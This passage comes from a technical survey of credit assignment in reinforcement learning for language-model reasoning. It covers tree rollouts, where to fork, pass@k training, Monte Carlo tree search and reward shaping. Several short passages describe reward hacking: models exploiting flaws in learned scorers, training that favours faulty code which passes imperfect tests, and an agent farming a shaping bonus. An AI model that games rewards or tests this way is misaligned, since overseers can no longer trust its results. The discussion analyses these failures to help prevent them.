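where $s$ is the standard deviation of the true values across thoughts, $a_i$ is the credit that thought $i$ would get without any errors, and $\delta_{ik}$ is 1 if $i = k$ and 0 otherwise. Squaring the derivatives, multiplying each by its error variance and adding them up gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat A_i) \approx \frac{1}{M s^2} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(\delta_{ik} - \frac{1}{K} - \frac{a_i a_k}{K-1}\right)^2 \sigma_k^2$$

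As $K$ grows, the bracket for thought $i$ itself approaches 1. The squared brackets for the other thoughts shrink like $1/K^2$, so even their sum disappears. This leaves

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat A_i) \to \frac{\sigma_i^2}{M s^2}$$

More thoughts make the average and the standard deviation more precise, but only more answers to thought $i$ add information about that thought.

If a thought leads to a right answer half the time, its answer variance is 0.25. If the variance of values across thoughts is 0.04, the floor is 0.25/0.04 = 6.25 with one answer per thought and about 1.56 with four. These figures are best read as ratios of noise to signal, because the derivation assumes small errors and divides by the true spread of values, whereas the program divides by the observed spread, which the noise widens. If the average success rate is also one half, this thought gets a credit of +1 or −1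 from a single answer, so the variance of its credit is 1. With four answers, the variance is about 0.68. Dividing by the observed spread therefore lowers the floor but doesn't remove it.

The floor applies to each thought's credit, not to the gradient, which averages over all thoughts and becomes more precise as their number grows. Wang and colleagues call branching "potentially necessary", but it is necessary only if the aim is accurate credit for individual thoughts. Only experiments can show whether branching is the better use of a budget. They compared four thoughts with four answers each against 16 thoughts with one answer each, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small model for text and images. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once in 10 or 32 attempts.

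| | 4 thoughts, 4 answers each | 16 thoughts, 1 answer each |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 10 attempts | 14.70 | 12.89 |
| Mathematics, 32 attempts | 27.60 | 21.72 |
| Programming, 10 attempts | 11.69 | 11.92 |
| Programming, 32 attempts | 14.70 | 14.12 |
| Seconds per training step, mathematics | 133 | 225 |
| Seconds per training step, programming | 93 | 187 |

Both settings produce 16 answers, but the first is much faster because it requires only four chains of thought. The first setting was clearly better in mathematics and about equal in programming. The method assigns a single credit to a whole chain of thought, so it cannot separate good steps from bad ones. It also provides little training signal when the chain already states the result, since all the answers will then agree.

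### Where to fork

Forking at random points needs no extra calculation, but it wastes branches wherever the model is almost certain to write the same thing again. A common alternative is to fork where the *entropy* is high, which means that the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. He and colleagues tested several rules on WebShop:

| Where the program forks | Success rate (%) |
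|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | 60.8 |
| Random points | 64.5 |
| Equal spacing | 65.2 |
| Highest entropy | 67.8 |
| Largest differences in value, according to a separate value network | 68.4 |

TreeRL picks forks where the model happened to write an improbable token, so the original branch at each fork begins with an unusual token, while the new branches are ordinary samples. This makes the original branch less typical than the new ones. Picking forks by entropy avoids this problem because entropy depends only on the prefix.

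A more basic objection comes from Khomich, Hermansson and Hakimi (2026), in *EPIG-Tree*. Entropy is high whenever the model has many ways to continue, even if they all mean the same. A model may be undecided between "so" and "therefore", and a fork there costs as much as one between 25 pairs and 50 pairs but yields no information about the reasoning. Khomich and colleagues split the noise in the gradient at a prefix into two parts. *Decision uncertainty* comes from differences in value between the possible next actions, and new branches reduce it. *Continuation uncertainty* comes from chance events after an action, and repeated branches from the same action reduce it. Neither part contains entropy as such. They also derive how many repeated branches $n_e$ each action $e$ should get:

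$$n_e \propto \frac{w_e \,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(e) \rVert\, \sigma_e}{\sqrt{c_e}}$$

Here $w_e$ is the action's weight in training, $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the reward after the action, and $c_e$ is the compute a branch requires. The norm in the middle measures how strongly the action's probability responds to a change in the parameters. The program uses entropy only to propose candidate forks. It then samples a few trial branches and chooses the forks where values differ most, accounting for the gradient and the compute.

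The evidence for this rule is mixed. Khomich and colleagues used it to train a small model to play Wordle, a word-guessing game with several turns. The model won 85.0% of games, compared with 82.5% with entropy-based forks, 80.5% with uniform forks and 79.0% with plain GRPO. The lead over entropy is slight, and each method had only two runs. On mathematics problems that the model solves in a single response, trees beat GRPO, but the differences between rules for placing the forks were within the noise. Fixing a programming error mattered far more than the choice of rule. The error had applied the credit to a short stretch of text that did not include the answer, and correcting it raised accuracy on a hard version of GSM8K from 54.7% to 78.1%.

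Other researchers look for differences in content using less computation. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) takes a finished response, has the model generate one token from each of many points along it, and uses these tokens to find where the model's predictions shift. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) still uses entropy but measures it over whole sentences, and it gives extra credit to segments whose meaning differs from that of their siblings.

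In *Attention as a Compass*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) choose where to fork using attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text when it computes the next token. Their method, AttnRL, scores each step by how much attention it gets from steps at least four places later, then forks at the two earliest steps among the top 20%. To test the score, they blocked a model's attention to one step at a time on AIME problems. Blocking a step with a high attention score reduced accuracy more than blocking one with high entropy, and blocking early steps reduced it more than blocking late ones.

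This test shows which steps later text depends on. But a fork also needs plausible alternatives, and the model may write an influential step the same way every time. With a 7-billion-parameter model, AttnRL averaged 68.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.9% for TreeRL and 66.3% for GRPO. AttnRL also changes how many branches each problem gets and which problems enter a batch, so the choice of forks may account for only part of the difference.

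A model can also look for its own mistakes. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, return to a point inside a failed response, which they call a reset. In Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO), the program picks this point at random. In Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), the model identifies the first faulty step among its own numbered steps, and the program returns to just before it. By default, the model then writes four new endings from the reset point and four new responses from the beginning. The program computes GRPO credit separately within each set of four and leaves the shared prefix out of the update. It discards the failed response, so both sets contain only newly sampled text after their starting points.

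Their theory gives a reason to search for such points. Suppose the model has a clearly better next step available at only a share $p$ of the prefixes it reaches. A perfect detector of these prefixes would reduce the number of samples needed for a guaranteed improvement by a factor of $1/p^2$, or 100 if $p$ is 0.1. A real model is far from perfect at finding them. Samanta and colleagues compared SRPO's choices on programming problems with those of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the resets went back far enough to remove the error. At least one of the four new endings succeeded after 28.7% of these resets, compared with 16.3% of those that left the error in the prefix.

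RRPO performed about as well as GRPO, so forking at random brought no clear benefit. SRPO had the best score on seven of ten benchmarks with Qwen2.5-14B and on six of ten with OLMo-3-7B, and it learned two to three times faster than GRPO on programming problems. But the results varied a lot between runs. On physics questions, Qwen averaged 45.5% with a standard deviation of 11.8 points. On Olympiad problems like those it had trained on, it scored 25.5%, down from 26.0% before training, so the gains on other subjects are hard to attribute to better mathematical reasoning.

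When different attempts at a task pass through the same state, a successful attempt can show where to fork. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*, compare each running attempt with earlier successes on the same task. If the model reaches a state that a successful attempt also visited but chooses a different action, the program starts a sibling branch with the successful action. They prove that actions drawn from successes at a state raise the chance of success, on average, by the variance of the actions' values divided by the value of the state. If all actions are equally good, as when they differ only in wording, the expected gain is zero. Exact matches are easy to find in a simulated household but unlikely in free-form reasoning, where two chains of thought seldom contain the same text.

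### Sharing and exploration under a fixed budget

With a fixed number of responses, the more of them share an opening, the fewer independent openings there are. A single tree gives many comparisons between sibling branches, but if its opening is poor, every branch starts badly.

*TreeAdv* (Cao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tests this trade-off. It forks responses where entropy exceeds a threshold and gives each shared segment the average GRPO credit of its leaves. In the six-leaf tree, opening A would get (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about +0.33, and each ending would get +1 or −1. Ordinary GRPO on the same six responses would give the three copies of opening A credits of +1, +1 and −1, which add up to the same total as one third for each copy. The two updates are therefore the same until they are changed by clipping, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability and affects positive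 and negative credits differently. Most of any gain over GRPO should come from how TreeAdv samples responses.

Cao and colleagues divided 16 responses per problem among one, two or four trees. The best division depended on the model:

- Qwen3-8B after instruction tuning, in which a model learns to follow requests, did best and trained most steadily with one tree.
- The base version of the same model, without that tuning, did best with four trees, and with one tree its accuracy levelled off early.

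The paper concludes that a base model gains more from trying different openings, while a tuned model gains more from the less noisy comparisons within one tree. The four-tree setting for the base model also used the most tokens.

The main experiments all used four trees. With its thinking mode off, the tuned model averaged 49.4% on ten benchmarks, compared with 46.2% with GRPO, and its answers were a quarter shorter. The base model gained less, scoring 31.7% compared with 31.0% with GRPO. Each method's reported score comes from the checkpoint that did best on the test benchmarks, so all the scores are somewhat inflated.

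TreeRL did badly in this comparison. It brought the base model to only 20.6% and the tuned model to 29.9%, barely above the tuned model's 29.5% before training. Hou and colleagues had found TreeRL two to three points better than independent sampling, and Liu and colleagues found it slightly better than GRPO. These studies used different models and training settings, which evidently affect how tree methods rank.

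### What trees cost

Since a branch generates only half a response on average, *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple rule for comparing budgets. A set of $M$ trees, each with one complete response and $N$ additional branches, costs about as much as $G$ independent responses when

$$M\left(1 + \frac{N}{2}\right) \approx G$$

The six-leaf tree has two complete responses and two additional branches for each, so generating it takes about as much compute as generating four independent responses. Forking later takes less compute but leaves less of the response to vary.

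Sharing a beginning saves computation during sampling, but not always during the update. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind*, the training program processes all 12 responses to a problem as separate sequences, repeating the shared text each time. *ClawGym II* (2026) counts each shared prefix only once in the update, which also keeps heavily forked responses from dominating the update, but it does not pass credit between sibling branches.

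Trees also add waiting time. Most of these programs have to finish the first responses before they can choose where to fork, which means each update needs two rounds of sampling. AttnRL runs the second round for one batch of problems alongside the first round for the next, so some responses come from a slightly older version of the policy. Snapshots add little waiting time in comparison, since He and colleagues measured 1.9 seconds for a snapshot on SWE-bench Verified and 182 seconds for an average response.

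Reducing the compute needed for each response does not necessarily reduce the compute needed for training. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, Zhao and colleagues counted the tokens each method had sampled by the time it reached its best score. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a method that forks at random used 0.49 billion tokens and reached 77.3%, while GRPO used 0.38 billion and reached 77.6%. Their own method used 0.32 billion and reached 93.8%, but it also imitates successful actions and keeps a record of past scores.

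Several of these papers have authors at large companies, including Huawei, Meta, Kuaishou and Alibaba Cloud. The experiments use existing open-weight models, mostly with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and none of the papers mentions a released model that a laboratory trained with trees of branches.

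## Rewarding the best branch instead of the average branch

Suppose a model has just paired the odd numbers from 1 to 99, and eight branches from that point give three right answers. A training program can use these branches in three ways:

- It can average them. The prefix then has an estimated value of 3/8, and the pairing gets the difference from the value before it, as in VinePPO.
- It can pick one of the three right branches and train the model to write that text, which is *imitation* of a winner.
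- It can reward the pairing for the best result among the eight branches. One right answer is enough for a reward of 1, the same as if all eight were right.

Imitation and a best-of-k reward both select the best branch, but imitation credits the words of that branch, while the reward credits the prefix that all k branches share.

### Imitating the winner

STaR, a method from 2022, is an early case of imitation. As *DeepSeek-R1* summarizes it, STaR fine-tunes the model on only its own chains of thought that led to correct final answers, then repeats the process with the improved model. The idea follows *expert iteration*, which researchers developed for board games. In expert iteration, a slow search finds better moves than the network would choose by itself, the network learns to imitate them, and the stronger network then makes the next search stronger. STaR searches only by sampling repeatedly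 and checking the answers. When building R1, DeepSeek likewise fine-tuned the model on selected samples between two rounds of reinforcement learning.

Training a model to imitate a single winning response makes every token in it more probable, as GRPO does when the answer is right. That includes the idle remark and the miscount in the sum of odd numbers. Comparing sibling branches changes the probability only of the text after the fork.

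Imitation becomes more discriminating as the number of winners grows. By Bayes' rule, the frequency of a step among successful branches is

$$\Pr(\text{step } i \mid h_{i-1}, R=1) = \pi_\theta(\text{step } i \mid h_{i-1}) \cdot \frac{V(h_i)}{V(h_{i-1})}$$

A model that perfectly imitated a very large number of its own winners would therefore multiply each step's probability by the value after the step divided by the value before it. The idle remark has a ratio of 1, so its probability stays the same. If the miscount lowers the value from 0.8 to 0.4, imitation halves its probability, even though every copy of the miscount in the training set comes from a response with a right answer. So imitation assigns credit to steps, but only through how often they appear in the winners. Hard problems yield few winners, which makes these frequencies hard to estimate. Imitation also discards the failed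 branches, where a harmful step would appear most often.

### What the best of k branches favours

If a prefix has value $V$, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent branches ends in a right answer is

$$B_k(V) = 1 - (1-V)^k$$

The table compares two steps that each raise the value by 0.15.

| Value before and after the step | Advantage | Best-of-8 success before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
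| 0.05 → 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.34 → 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 → 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.999997 → 1.000000 | 0.000003 |

Averaging gives the two steps equal credit. The best-of-8 rule favours a step that introduces a workable approach where most attempts fail. It gives almost no credit to a step that makes an already promising solution more reliable, such as a check of the arithmetic. With right-or-wrong rewards, both rules always rank two steps from the same prefix in the same order, because $B_k$ rises with $V$, and differ only in the size of the gap between them.

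With graded rewards, the average and best-of-k can also rank steps differently. Suppose the reward in a programming task is the share of tests that the code passes. A safe approach always passes 60% of the tests, while a risky one passes all of them with probability 0.3 and otherwise none. The safe approach has the higher average reward, 0.6 against 0.3, but the risky one has the higher expected best-of-k reward from $k = 3$ onwards. At $k = 4$, it reaches $1 - 0.7^4 = 0.76$, against 0.60 for the safe approach. Best-of-k therefore favours steps that occasionally lead to an excellent result, even when more dependable steps have a higher average.

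*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) illustrates how rewarding the best branch favours risk, using a policy that draws a number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reward is the square of the number if it lies between 0 and 1, and zero otherwise. As $k$ grows, the best mean for the distribution moves closer to 1. More draws then exceed 1 and earn nothing, but this matters less because only the best of the $k$ draws counts.

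Best-of-k credit for single steps also has a bias that the ordinary advantage lacks. Suppose the model chooses with equal probability between a method that always works and one that never does. Before the choice, eight branches contain a right answer with probability 0.996, because at least one will probably try the good method. After the choice, all eight use the same method, so choosing the good one earns a credit of only 0.004, while choosing the bad one earns −0.996. The average policy gradient is unaffected, because it depends on the difference between the two credits, which is still 1. But reading the credits as a measure of each step's worth would badly underrate the good method.

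### Training for pass@k

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ complete responses is right. It was first used to evaluate models that write code, where a program can test several attempts and keep one that works. It became a training objective partly because ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable answers can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large $k$. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes evidence of this from several algorithms and model families. The model concentrates on solutions it already finds often and loses some that it found rarely.

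For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, the gradient of pass@k is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, p$$

On any single problem, the gradient of the best-branch objective points in the same direction as the ordinary gradient. The objective therefore changes how much each problem counts, but not how credit is divided among the steps of a solution.

Other training rules also weight problems by difficulty, often without any such intention. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that plain REINFORCE maximizes the average of $p$, that averaging over correct responses maximizes roughly $\log p$, and that GRPO maximizes roughly the arcsine of $\sqrt{p}$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the logarithm to repeated attempts:

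$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla_\theta\, \text{pass@}k$$

Training a model to imitate its successful responses, averaging over only those responses, therefore already optimizes a mixture of pass@k objectives. With $N$ responses per problem, the sum stops at $k = N$. The table shows how much weight each rule gives a problem.

| Training rule | Solved 5% of the time | Solved 50% of the time | Solved 95% of the time |
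|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO (idealized) | 4.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Average over right answers, 16 responses | 11.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| pass@8 | 5.6 | 0.06 | below 0.00001 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, because multiplying the whole row by a constant has the same effect as changing the size of the training step. Pass@8 gives the hardest of these problems about 90 times the weight of the middle one, while averaging over right answers gives it less than six times as much. GRPO is the only rule that gives extra weight to problems the model has almost mastered.

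*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* turns its formula into a training method, MaxRL, by dividing the gradient by the number of right responses instead of the number of all responses. Trained with MaxRL, two Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters matched or beat GRPO's pass@1 on four mathematics benchmarks. In seven of eight comparisons, their pass@k was also higher than before training. With a perfect checker to pick out the right answer, the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than the GRPO models to reach the same result.

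Walder and Karkhanis train for pass@k directly. From $n$ responses, of which $c$ are right, their program gives each right response a reward of $k/n$. Each wrong response gets $k/n$ times the estimated chance that $k-1$ of the other responses, picked at random, include a right one. With $n = 8$, $k = 4$ and one right answer, the right response gets 0.50 and each wrong one gets 0.21. With four right answers, the rewards are 0.50 and 0.49, so the model learns almost nothing from the difference. With five or more, the rewards are equal, since any four responses include a right one. The table shows the results on MATH, in percent, for two open-weight models.

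| Model | Trained for | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | pass@1 | 22.24 | 37.08 | 42.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | pass@8 | 20.69 | 42.62 | 48.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | pass@1 | 51.15 | 55.41 | 56.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | pass@8 | 48.63 | 59.04 | 61.88 |

Each model gained five to six points at 16 attempts and lost two or three at one attempt. This loss is surprising because, on any single problem, a change that improves one score also improves the other. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, attribute it to the parameters that all problems share. An update that helps with hard problems can hurt on easy ones, and pass@k gives most of its weight to the hard ones. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for pass@8 in five runs. After 500 steps, pass@8 had risen by 1.65 points and pass@1 had fallen by 2.40. Consistent with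 this explanation, the gradients for pass@1 and pass@8 were nearly perpendicular at the start and pointed in partly opposite directions by step 125.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, found no loss in pass@1. Their basic method divides the responses into groups of $k$, gives each group the reward of its best member, and passes the group's credit to all its members. A wrong response can therefore earn positive credit because it shares a group with a right one. They see this as an advantage, since failed attempts may contain useful ideas. Pass@k rose steadily, and further training for pass@1 then produced additional gains. Their models had already gone through ordinary training, which may have affected the result. Barakat and colleagues' theory allows both outcomes, since it predicts a loss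 only where progress on hard problems conflicts with progress on the rest. Walder and Karkhanis likewise report gains on both measures when they change $k$ during training.

Davis and Recht are sceptical that any of these weightings is better in principle. A flexible enough model would reach the same optimum under all of them, answering correctly every time, so the choice affects only how training gets there. They compare the debate over GRPO and REINFORCE to old disputes over which error function is best for classification, where the best choice depends on the task.

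With graded rewards, the choice also changes which responses the model should prefer. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of the gradient that credits a response only for the amount by which it beats the best of $k-1$ others. If four programs pass 100%, 60%, 60% and 0% of the tests, only the first gets credit, of 0.4. If two programs pass every test, neither gets any, because removing one would leave the best result unchanged. These credits are never negative, which makes the gradient noisy. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, subtracting a suitable baseline reduced the gradient's variance by 77.4% compared with Walder and Karkhanis's method. Pass@256 improved by 2.4% on that model and by 5.2% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

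*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary training on single responses can reach the same optimal policy as pass@k training when the objective penalizes moving away from the original model. To do this, the program multiplies each problem's rewards by $k(1-p^*)^{k-1}$, where $p^*$ is the optimal policy's success rate. It can calculate this factor from samples drawn once, before training. In experiments on mathematics and code, this approach performed as well as a method that samples several responses per problem, while using a fraction of the compute.

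### Selecting with an imperfect scorer

A best-of-k rule magnifies small flaws in the scoring. If a prefix makes no progress on a multiple-choice question with four options, each branch guesses right with probability 0.25, so the best-of-8 reward is 0.90. Averaging would give the prefix 0.25, the same as the bare question, so the useless reasoning would get no credit.

Wrong answers that pass the check have a similar effect. Suppose a prefix leads to correct code 1% of the time and the tests accept 5% of faulty programs. About 6% of branches then pass, and five in six of those are faulty. The best-of-8 reward is 0.39, although the chance of a correct program among the eight is only 0.08. If the model is trained to imitate the winning branches, it mostly learns to write faulty code that passes the tests, and the next round of sampling starts from that model.

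Selecting the best branch with a learned scorer also favors branches that the scorer overrates by chance. If the scorer's errors are random and vary as much as the true quality of the branches, on average half of the winner's apparent lead is error. Systematic errors are worse, because the model can learn to trigger them. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that learned scorers were kept out of R1-Zero's training because the model would exploit their flaws, but that process reward models, which score individual steps, were useful for ranking a fixed set of responses or guiding a search. Large-scale training is riskier than ranking a few responses because the model has thousands of updates in which to learn to exploit the flaws.

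Choosing among several attempts without a scorer is less accurate than choosing with a perfect one. On AIME 2024, R1 answered 79.8% of problems correctly on the first attempt and 86.7% when it used the most common answer from several attempts. A perfect selector with 64 attempts would have reached 90.0%.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Programs for board games combine averaging and selection in *Monte Carlo tree search*. In the tree, each node is a position or, for a language model, a prefix. The program repeats four operations:

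1. **Pick.** Starting at the root, it moves at each node to the child with the highest score, until it reaches a node with room for a new child.
2. **Expand.** It adds a new child, such as another step of reasoning.
3. **Evaluate.** It plays the game to the end, or finishes the solution, and records the reward. Some programs use a value network's prediction instead.
4. **Back up.** It adds the result to the totals of every node on the path back to the root.

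In the standard version, called UCT, the score of a child is

$$\frac{W}{n} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

Here $W$ is the total reward from the child's $n$ visits, $N$ is the number of visits to its parent, and $c$ sets how much the program explores. The left-hand term favours children that have done well, and the right-hand term favours those with few visits. In the six-leaf tree for the sum of odd numbers, opening A has two right answers from three branches and opening B has one from three. With $c = 1$, their scores are 1.44 and 1.11, so the next branch continues A. If two more branches from A fail, its score drops to 1.04 while B's rises to 1.17, so the program continues B next.

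The search visits better children more often, so they carry most of the weight in the average it backs up. With enough visits, a node's value approaches that of its best child. The value therefore measures how well the model could do from that prefix with search, whereas VinePPO's estimate measures how well the model does without it.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, uses expert iteration with tree search as the expert. It trains its network to choose each move in proportion to how often the search visited it and to predict who wins the game. The next search uses the improved network.

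### DeepSeek's failed attempts and the debate over o1

DeepSeek's researchers tried the same with text. They had the model mark its reasoning steps with tags, used a trained value model to guide the search for answers, trained both models on the results, and repeated the process. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons why this did not scale. First, a chess position allows a limited number of moves, but the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. When the researchers capped the number of continuations at each node, the model could get stuck in solutions that were only locally best. Second, the value model guides every step of the search, and the researchers found it hard to train one accurate enough for the system to keep improving.

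They also gave up on process reward models for training. Besides the problem of exploitation, they found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from other models may be poor, and human labels don't scale. They say their failures do not rule out either approach, and they publish no measurements of these attempts. Much of the criticism concerns learned reward models, which methods such as VinePPO and TreeRL replace with sampled branches and a check of the final answer. These methods still have the problems of dividing reasoning into steps and needing a lot of compute.

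The report mattered because many people believed that OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model released in September 2024, relied on search. OpenAI had published a graph showing that accuracy rose with the compute spent on answering, but had not explained how it controlled that compute. The researcher Nathan Lambert at first inferred that o1 received rewards for individual steps during training and ran a shallow search when answering. He reversed himself in December 2024 in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, arguing that large-scale reinforcement learning on final answers could explain everything OpenAI had shown. For example, the graph could come from sampling many responses and sorting them by length. He still suspected that other language models found the mistakes in failed chains and wrote a next step from which o1 could continue.

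This was an outsider's inference. One reader replied that OpenAI could have searched during training and then rewritten the results as single chains, in which case o1's visible reasoning would show no trace of the search. *DeepSeek-R1*, published a month later, showed that a model can match o1's score on AIME 2024 without tree search or step rewards. R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for o1. This result doesn't show whether OpenAI used search.

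Search has since returned to training in simpler forms. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Efficient Reasoning via Semantically Diverse Exploration*, describe their method, ROSE, as based on Monte Carlo tree search, but it forks where the likely next tokens differ in meaning instead of picking nodes by their value. It values each node by the plain average of its branches and gives less credit to correct answers that are longer than necessary. *DeepSearch* (2025) stays closer to Monte Carlo tree search, but it selects promising nodes from anywhere in the tree instead of walking down from the root each time. It worked best when the wrong branch it trained on was the one the model had written most confidently. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration*, use the tree only to make responses more varied. Their program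 forks at uncertain points, continues each branch for a while and drops those that remain too similar. Models learned 131% faster on average, and their final pass@1 was 4.2% higher.

Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with ROSE solved 55.75% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 49.64% for GRPO. This gain is uncertain because each figure is the best score at any point during training, and two of the four benchmarks are AIME sets of 30 problems, where each problem is worth 3.3 points.

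## Whose later attempts a step has to help

If a program gives every step its exact advantage, calculated from branches that the policy itself completes, it trains the same model on average as learning only from final answers, because the expected gradient points in the same direction. To change the goal, the program has to change something else, such as the *prover*, the model that completes the branches. The prover can be a stronger model, a weaker one, or the same model under different instructions.

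### The same goal with less noise

Training on the outcome alone gives every step the weight $R$. From the prefix $h_i$ onwards, $R$ is equal to $V(h_i)$ on average, so the program can use $V(h_i)$ as the weight of step $i$ without changing the expected gradient. The previous value, $V(h_{i-1})$, is already settled when the model writes the step. It therefore works as a baseline, and subtracting it makes no difference on average either. If $g_i$ is the direction that makes step $i$ more probable,

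$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i R\, g_i\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i V(h_i)\, g_i\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i A_i\, g_i\Big]$$

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rewarding Progress* that adding $\alpha$ times each advantage to the outcome reward gives $(1+\alpha)\nabla_\theta J$, a longer gradient in the same direction. They give VinePPO as an example.

The result is the same if the program credits a step with its own advantage and all later ones:

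$$A_i + A_{i+1} + \dots + A_n = R - V(h_{i-1})$$

Every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum *telescopes*. Suppose the model starts with a 0.5 chance of finding the sum of the odd numbers. Its chance rises to 0.8 after the pairing, falls to 0.4 after the miscount and ends at 1 with the corrected answer. The advantages are +0.3, −0.4 and +0.6. They add up to 0.5, which is the final reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.5.

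Reinforcement learning has a general version of this result, called potential-based reward shaping. Bonuses for intermediate progress can easily go wrong. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer-playing program that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a bonus is harmless if it has the form

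$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after an action, $\Phi$ is any score for states (the *potential*), and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, which is 1 here. Moving away from the ball then costs as much as reaching it earned. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds that the potential must be zero when an episode ends. If the potential is the value of the prefix, the outcome reward plus this bonus gives every step exactly its advantage.

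Values change as the policy learns, and sources differ on whether the guarantee still holds when they do. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* cites a 2012 proof that it does, while *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly. The derivation above avoids the problem because it covers a single update, and the program keeps all the values fixed for that update.

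Branching therefore makes the gradient estimate more precise without changing what it estimates. The reward of a single response depends on all the random choices made after a step, and averaging over branches removes much of that noise.

If the value of a prefix can be predicted accurately, training may not need the rest of the response. Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, have the policy model itself predict this value. On problems where its predictions have proved accurate, the program samples only a 10,000-token chunk, rather than a whole response of up to 50,000 tokens, and uses the predicted value at the end of the chunk as the reward. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way on Olympiad proofs passed GRPO's best score of 18.5% with 2.5 times less sampling compute, and peaked at 20.6%. Runs that used the predictions on every problem levelled off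 early, as did runs with 2,000-token chunks.

### What breaks the equivalence

The derivation assumes exact advantages and steps sampled from the current policy, and training programs depart from it in several ways.

Programs often make several updates with the same responses to reduce sampling. During these updates, PPO and GRPO divide each token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote it. Clipping stops a token from contributing to the gradient if this ratio rises above $1+\varepsilon$ and the token has positive credit, or if it falls below $1-\varepsilon$ and the token has negative credit. Step credit changes the sign of some tokens' credit, and therefore which limit applies to them. For example, a miscount in a response with a right answer has positive credit under GRPO, so the upper limit applies, but negative credit under VinePPO, so the lower limit applies. *Probe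 with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that clipping has no effect while the old and new policies are identical, so it doesn't affect the first update after sampling.

*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) shows that clipping and reusing old advantages both bias the gradient, and it bounds the bias. The practical importance of this bias is disputed. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before it reaches the clipping limit, but one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), some researchers used this asymmetry to explain why models had improved after training on random rewards, while others attributed those gains to flaws in training and evaluation.

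Normalization also changes the training objective. Davis and Recht showed that dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards changes how much each problem counts. Dividing separately at every fork in a tree also changes how much each prefix counts within a problem, so it can change the direction of the update even for a single problem.

Keeping only successful responses, as STaR does, has a similar effect across problems. It also undermines the baseline, because subtracting $V(h_{i-1})$ is harmless only if the steps are a fair sample of what the policy writes at that prefix, and successful responses contain more good steps than such a sample would.

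Finally, a tree can sample some prefixes too often. If one prefix gets eight branches and another gets two, the first has four times the influence on the update, even if the policy writes both equally often. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) points out that this generally changes the target of the gradient, even when every advantage is correct on average. It proves that weighting the branches at each fork so that their weights add up to one restores the ordinary average, as long as the decision to fork and the weights depend only on the prefix. Choosing forks by how earlier branches turned out violates that condition.

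So if a model trained on its own step advantages outperforms one trained on outcomes, the gain must come from lower noise or from departures like these.

### Provers that can tell steps apart

With another model $\mu$ as the prover, the value $V^\mu(h)$ is the probability that $\mu$ reaches a right answer from the prefix $h$, and the advantage of a step is the change in this probability:

$$A_i^\mu = V^\mu(h_i) - V^\mu(h_{i-1})$$

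Setlur and colleagues call this *progress* and give each step the credit $V(h_i) + \alpha A_i^\mu$. The first term measures how well the policy does after the step, and the second measures how much the step helps the prover.

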